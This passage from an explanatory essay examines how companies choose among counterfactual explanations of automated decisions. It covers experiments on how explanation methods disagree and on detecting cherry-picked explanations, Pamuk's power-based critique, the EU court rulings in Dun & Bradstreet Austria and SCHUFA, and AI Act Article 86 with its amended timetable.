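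An explanation can still help the honest seller find a mistake in the data, but only if it includes the right feature. Suppose the marketplace has recorded the seller's true rating of 4.0 as 3.5, and correcting it would lift the ban. If the marketplace uses a MAD of 400, it tells the seller only about the transactions. The seller checks the number of transactions, finds that it is correct and has no particular reason to check the rating. Giving several counterfactuals would solve this problem, which is the strongest case for following Wachter and colleagues' advice to do so.

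If all the data are correct, the seller has to argue against the rule itself. They might ask why 1,000 transactions a day should suggest fraud, or how many of the sellers banned under this rule turned out to be honest. To answer, the marketplace would need to give evidence about its other sellers, which a counterfactual about this seller doesn't contain. Without that evidence, an honest seller can follow the explanation and get back onto the marketplace, but they must give up a fifth of their transactions to satisfy a rule that may have been wrong about them.

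## Experiments and European law since 2023

De Vries argued from examples that whoever constructs a counterfactual explanation has some choice over what it includes. Computer scientists have since measured how much choice there is, and the EU's highest court has ruled on what companies must explain. This later work was not necessarily a response to hers, and neither of the two experimental papers described below cites her.

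### How much a company can leave out

Brughmans and colleagues released their study of disagreement between explanations in 2023 and published it in a journal in 2024. On each of 40 data sets, they trained a neural network and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They ran twelve explanation methods on 200 cases per model and data set, producing 192,000 explanations. Ten of the methods produce counterfactuals. The others are SHAP, which scores how much each feature contributed to a prediction, and Anchors, which searches for a rule that is enough to determine the prediction.

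One of their cases comes from Adult, a data set of American census records that researchers use to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The model predicted that a 26-year-old woman in local government earned less. One method changed only her capital gains, to $8,614. Another changed her age to 50 and her capital gains to $28,533. A third produced a 39-year-old man with a master's degree who had never married but was still recorded as a wife. One method found no counterfactual. The other nine changed 13 of the 14 features between them, and no feature appeared in every explanation. Someone choosing among the explanations could therefore have left out any one feature, including her sex, or included any one except capital losses.

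Brughmans and colleagues turned these two possibilities into measures. For each case, "relative feature exclusion" is the share of features that at least one explanation leaves out, and "relative feature span" is the share that at least one explanation includes. With all ten counterfactual methods available, exclusion averaged 99.6%, so a company could keep almost any single feature out of its explanation. Span averaged 62% for the random forests and 63% for the neural networks, but varied from about 20% to 100% between data sets.

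The exclusion figure is high partly because counterfactuals are meant to be short. The method with the shortest explanations changed about 15% of the features, so it left out 85% by itself, and many of those may not have mattered to the model. The more telling result is that features were rarely unavoidable. On the Adult dataset, which records sex and race, exclusion rounds to 100% for both models, so a company could almost always have found an explanation that mentioned neither. Brughmans and colleagues did not measure how often sex or race had affected the prediction, or whether any real company selects explanations this way.

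A doctor and a patient usually want the same thing from an explanation, but a bank and a rejected applicant do not. For cases where interests conflict, Brughmans and colleagues suggested that companies document how they arrived at their explanations and have a third party review the documentation.

### What an auditor could detect

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, examined how much such a third party could find out. They started with a definition. A company's "specification" consists of the models it considers, the methods it uses to generate counterfactuals, and a utility function u that scores each counterfactual. Together the models and methods produce a set of candidates for each person x, and u ranks them, with a fixed rule for ties. An explanation e is cherry-picked if

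rankₓ(e) > 1

In other words, the company gave an explanation other than the one that came first by its own criterion.

They illustrate this with a bank's refusal to lend to a 30-year-old woman who has a temporary job and an income of €25,000. There are five candidates.

| Hypothetical applicant who gets the loan | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Man, 30, temporary job, €28,000 | 2 | 1.044 |
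| Woman, 35, permanent job, €30,000 | 3 | 1.500 |
| Woman, 31, permanent job, €26,000 | 3 | 1.025 |
| Man, 32, temporary job, €35,000 | 3 | 1.470 |
| Man, 35, permanent job, €30,000 | 4 | 1.803 |

To calculate the distance, Hinns and colleagues rescaled income and age to run from 0 to 1 across these cases and counted a change of gender or job type as 1. They then squared the differences, added them and took the square root. For the 30-year-old man this gives √(0.3² + 1²) = 1.044.

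If the bank prefers explanations that change the fewest features, it has to tell the woman about the 30-year-old man, and she learns that her gender counted. But the bank can look at the candidate explanations first and then announce that it prefers the smallest distance, which is also a standard criterion. The 31-year-old woman then comes first, by a margin of 0.019, and the explanation no longer mentions gender. Hinns and colleagues call this "omittance", meaning that the company leaves part of what it really did out of the specification it discloses. De Vries had asked how anyone could say whether a change of gender is smaller than some other change, and in this example the answer determines whether the applicant hears about gender.

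The definition assumes that the specification is sound and that the company chose it without regard to the results. Under this definition, a bank that decided in advance never to mention gender would not be cherry-picking, even if this concealed discrimination. Hinns and colleagues say that they do not address whether a specification is fair, so de Vries's question about leaving out gender is left to whoever writes the specification.

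They distinguished three levels of access. With full access, an auditor has the company's code, data and models, and the random seeds, which are numbers that make a program's random choices repeatable. With partial access, some of this is missing, for instance because the model is private. With access to the explanations alone, the auditor can learn only what a group of rejected applicants could learn by comparing their letters.

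To test an auditor with full access, they simulated a company that used a random forest on the Adult data and generated ten candidate counterfactuals per person with DiCE, a program that makes random changes. The company secretly avoided explanations that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When it claimed to choose the nearest counterfactual, an auditor who reran the code found that some of its explanations were not the nearest. When it claimed to choose the one with the fewest changes, the auditor found no evidence of manipulation in the first ten cases, because candidates often tied on that count, but found it in eight of the first 100.

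Detection was harder with partial access. DiCE replaces one of the person's values with another person's, then tries two and so on, and returns the first version that changes the prediction, so its results depend heavily on chance. Hinns and colleagues tried 50 seeds for the model and 50 for DiCE, each with and without a ban on changing sensitive features, for a total of 200 runs on the same 500 people. In 25 of the 100 pairs of runs, the explanations were shorter on average with the ban, even though it removes options, apparently because it steered the search away from useless changes. An auditor who saw a single run could not tell whether long explanations came from the ban or from an unlucky seed.

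This result comes from one program that relies unusually heavily on chance, and Adult is the only data set the researchers name. They looked for cherry-picking only in quality scores such as the number of changes. An auditor who could query the model might do better by counting how often each feature appears in the explanations. If none of a company's 500 explanations mentioned sex but the auditor's own runs often did, the auditor would have reason to ask questions.

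Applicants who have only their letters can do very little. They would have to rule out every better explanation that some model and method might have produced, which is impossible without limits on the models and methods. They can do more if the company says it uses a simple model. Suppose a bank claims to use a linear model, which gives income the same weight for everyone. If it tells one applicant that an income above €50,000 would have secured the loan, and another that an income below €50,000 would have, its claim about the model must be false.

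Hinns and colleagues conclude that fixing standards in advance is better than looking for manipulation afterwards. Rerunning a company's code can show that an explanation could have come from the stated procedure, but not how many other explanations the company generated and discarded. They want companies to disclose every setting and use random seeds declared beforehand, and regulators to agree on specifications for each field, such as banking, covering the utility function, the changes that count as feasible and the types of model. A bank would then have few choices left to make after seeing the candidate explanations. Someone would still have to decide whether gender belongs in the explanations, but could do so openly and for all applicants at once, which would meet de Vries's objection to false neutrality.

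### Power to and power over

Zeynep Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that even a truthful and fairly chosen counterfactual about a government decision could leave people in a worse position than it seems. Pamuk distinguishes power-to, a person's ability to bring about what they want, from power-over, the ability to change what someone else does. A correct counterfactual increases people's power-to by telling them what to do, but it doesn't tell them why. They can therefore follow or ignore the advice but not assess it, which gives whoever selects it power over them.

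Pamuk imagines a child protection program that shows parents what would have lowered their risk score. They might have to give up alcohol, move house or get treatment for a mental illness, and with their child at stake they could hardly refuse. A social worker might demand the same, but Pamuk replies that parents can argue with a social worker, whose demands are also more likely to make sense to them. People who follow the program's recommendations also make its predictions more accurate, which makes it harder to reform.

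Pamuk thinks that disclosing everything about the model does not solve the problem, because most people need experts to interpret it, and those experts often work for the companies that build the systems. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has been unusually open about the program it uses to score reports about children, and commissioned outside evaluations. Researchers still disagree about whether the program is biased, and Pamuk writes that officials have not publicly defended the choices behind it.

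Pamuk therefore asks for a "system-level justification", in which officials publicly explain what a system is for, which errors they accept and who gains or loses. The main example is the algorithm that assigned A-level grades in the United Kingdom after the government cancelled exams during the pandemic. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost most. A counterfactual explanation for such a student would have been that they needed a higher rank in their school to get a better grade. The government instead explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep results in line with past years, so people could see whose choices had produced the outcome. Protests followed, and the head of the exam regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department resigned.

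This comes closer than any counterfactual to answering de Vries's question "How could it work differently?" But the case may make the remedy look more effective than it is. A whole year group received its grades together and might have protested whatever the government said, whereas a marketplace bans sellers one at a time. Pamuk's objection is also strongest against counterfactuals given without a public justification. A parent who needs to know what to do this month may want both. Neither Pamuk's argument nor the two experiments involved people who had received such explanations, so they show how explanations could go wrong rather than how recipients respond.

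### The ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22 at the Court of Justice of the European Union, began when a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the Court calls CK. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she could not afford it. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her the "meaningful information" that the GDPR requires, and the agency challenged the order in court, citing trade secrets. The agency had given CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally.

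In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had disclosed too little to CK. The agency disclosed nothing more, the city of Vienna declined to enforce the decision, and CK sued again. The judges in Vienna found it odd that, according to the information CK had received, her credit standing was very good. They appointed an expert, who thought CK needed the data used, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her on each factor, and the ranges within which people received the same value. The expert thought the agency should also supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule over a year, so that CK could check this information.

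The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of the result in their own case. It reasoned from the article's purpose, since people cannot properly use their Article 22 right to contest an automated decision if they do not understand the reasons for it. The Court also relied on the non-binding Recital 71. The judgment ruled out the narrow reading of Article 15 that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had defended in 2017, under which people could learn only how a system works in general.

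The company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data, even if the system is complex. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The expert's formula alone would therefore not have satisfied the law, even if a specialist might find it useful. The agency must also explain any difference between the score it reported to CK and the assessment that led to the refusal.

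A company also cannot refuse just by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that the GDPR does not allow this. An authority or judge may now see as much as an auditor with full access, although the experiments suggest that a company could still choose not to disclose explanations it had discarded.

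One paragraph of the judgment comes close to the 2018 proposal. The Court of Justice of the European Union wrote that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. The Court does not use the word "counterfactual", and it leaves the assessment to the national court.

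The paragraph also leaves most of de Vries's questions open. The expert gave CK's date of birth, address and sex as examples of the data behind her score. Perhaps she would have got the contract if she had been ten years older, had lived in another district or had been a man. The paragraph does not indicate which of these the agency should tell her, or how many. It gives no way to decide whether another district is a smaller change than ten more years, and it does not require the variation to be one she could make.

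Other parts of the judgment narrow the choice a little. The explanation should help people contest the decision, so an agency would find it hard to justify leaving out sex if sex had affected the outcome. People must also be able to understand which of their data the company used, so a single counterfactual about CK's address would probably not be enough. The Court pointed to the separate right to see one's data as the way to check whether they are correct. If the marketplace has recorded a seller's rating wrongly, the seller can therefore ask for the record instead of relying on the explanation.

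In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 (C-634/21), the Court had already held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if another company draws strongly on it. The ruling matters in cases like CK's, where one company calculates the score and another refuses the contract.

### The AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

These GDPR rights do not help someone when a human actually decides their case and uses a score as one input. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, addresses that gap by letting people require the organisation that used a high-risk system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies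 on agentliability-eu.pages.dev, this right applies even when a human is involved in the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right, so people like CK would still rely on the GDPR.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers the high-risk uses listed in an annex, apart from critical infrastructure. Credit scoring is on the list, but that entry excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, so a seller suspended by a system like Square's would probably gain nothing from Article 86. The article does not require counterfactuals, but an organisation still has to select the "main elements" of a decision, much as it would have to select a counterfactual.

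It is uncertain whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the Act's timetable in July 2026. In the amended text reproduced in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act applies from 2 August 2026 with certain exceptions. Article 86 is not among them, so on that wording the right already exists. But the exceptions include the rules that define high-risk systems. The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains that these rules will apply to the systems in the annex only from 2 December 2027. Until then, an organisation could argue that no system counts as high-risk and that it therefore owes nobody an explanation under Article 86.

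The regulation of July 2026 amends the AI Act and two other EU laws, on aviation and machinery, but does not change Article 22 of the GDPR. According to agentliability-eu.pages.dev, the European Commission put its proposed GDPR changes in a separate package, which it presented in November 2025 on the same day as the proposal for this regulation. Under that package, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would make it easier for a bank to automate refusals, so more people would depend on the explanation they receive afterwards.
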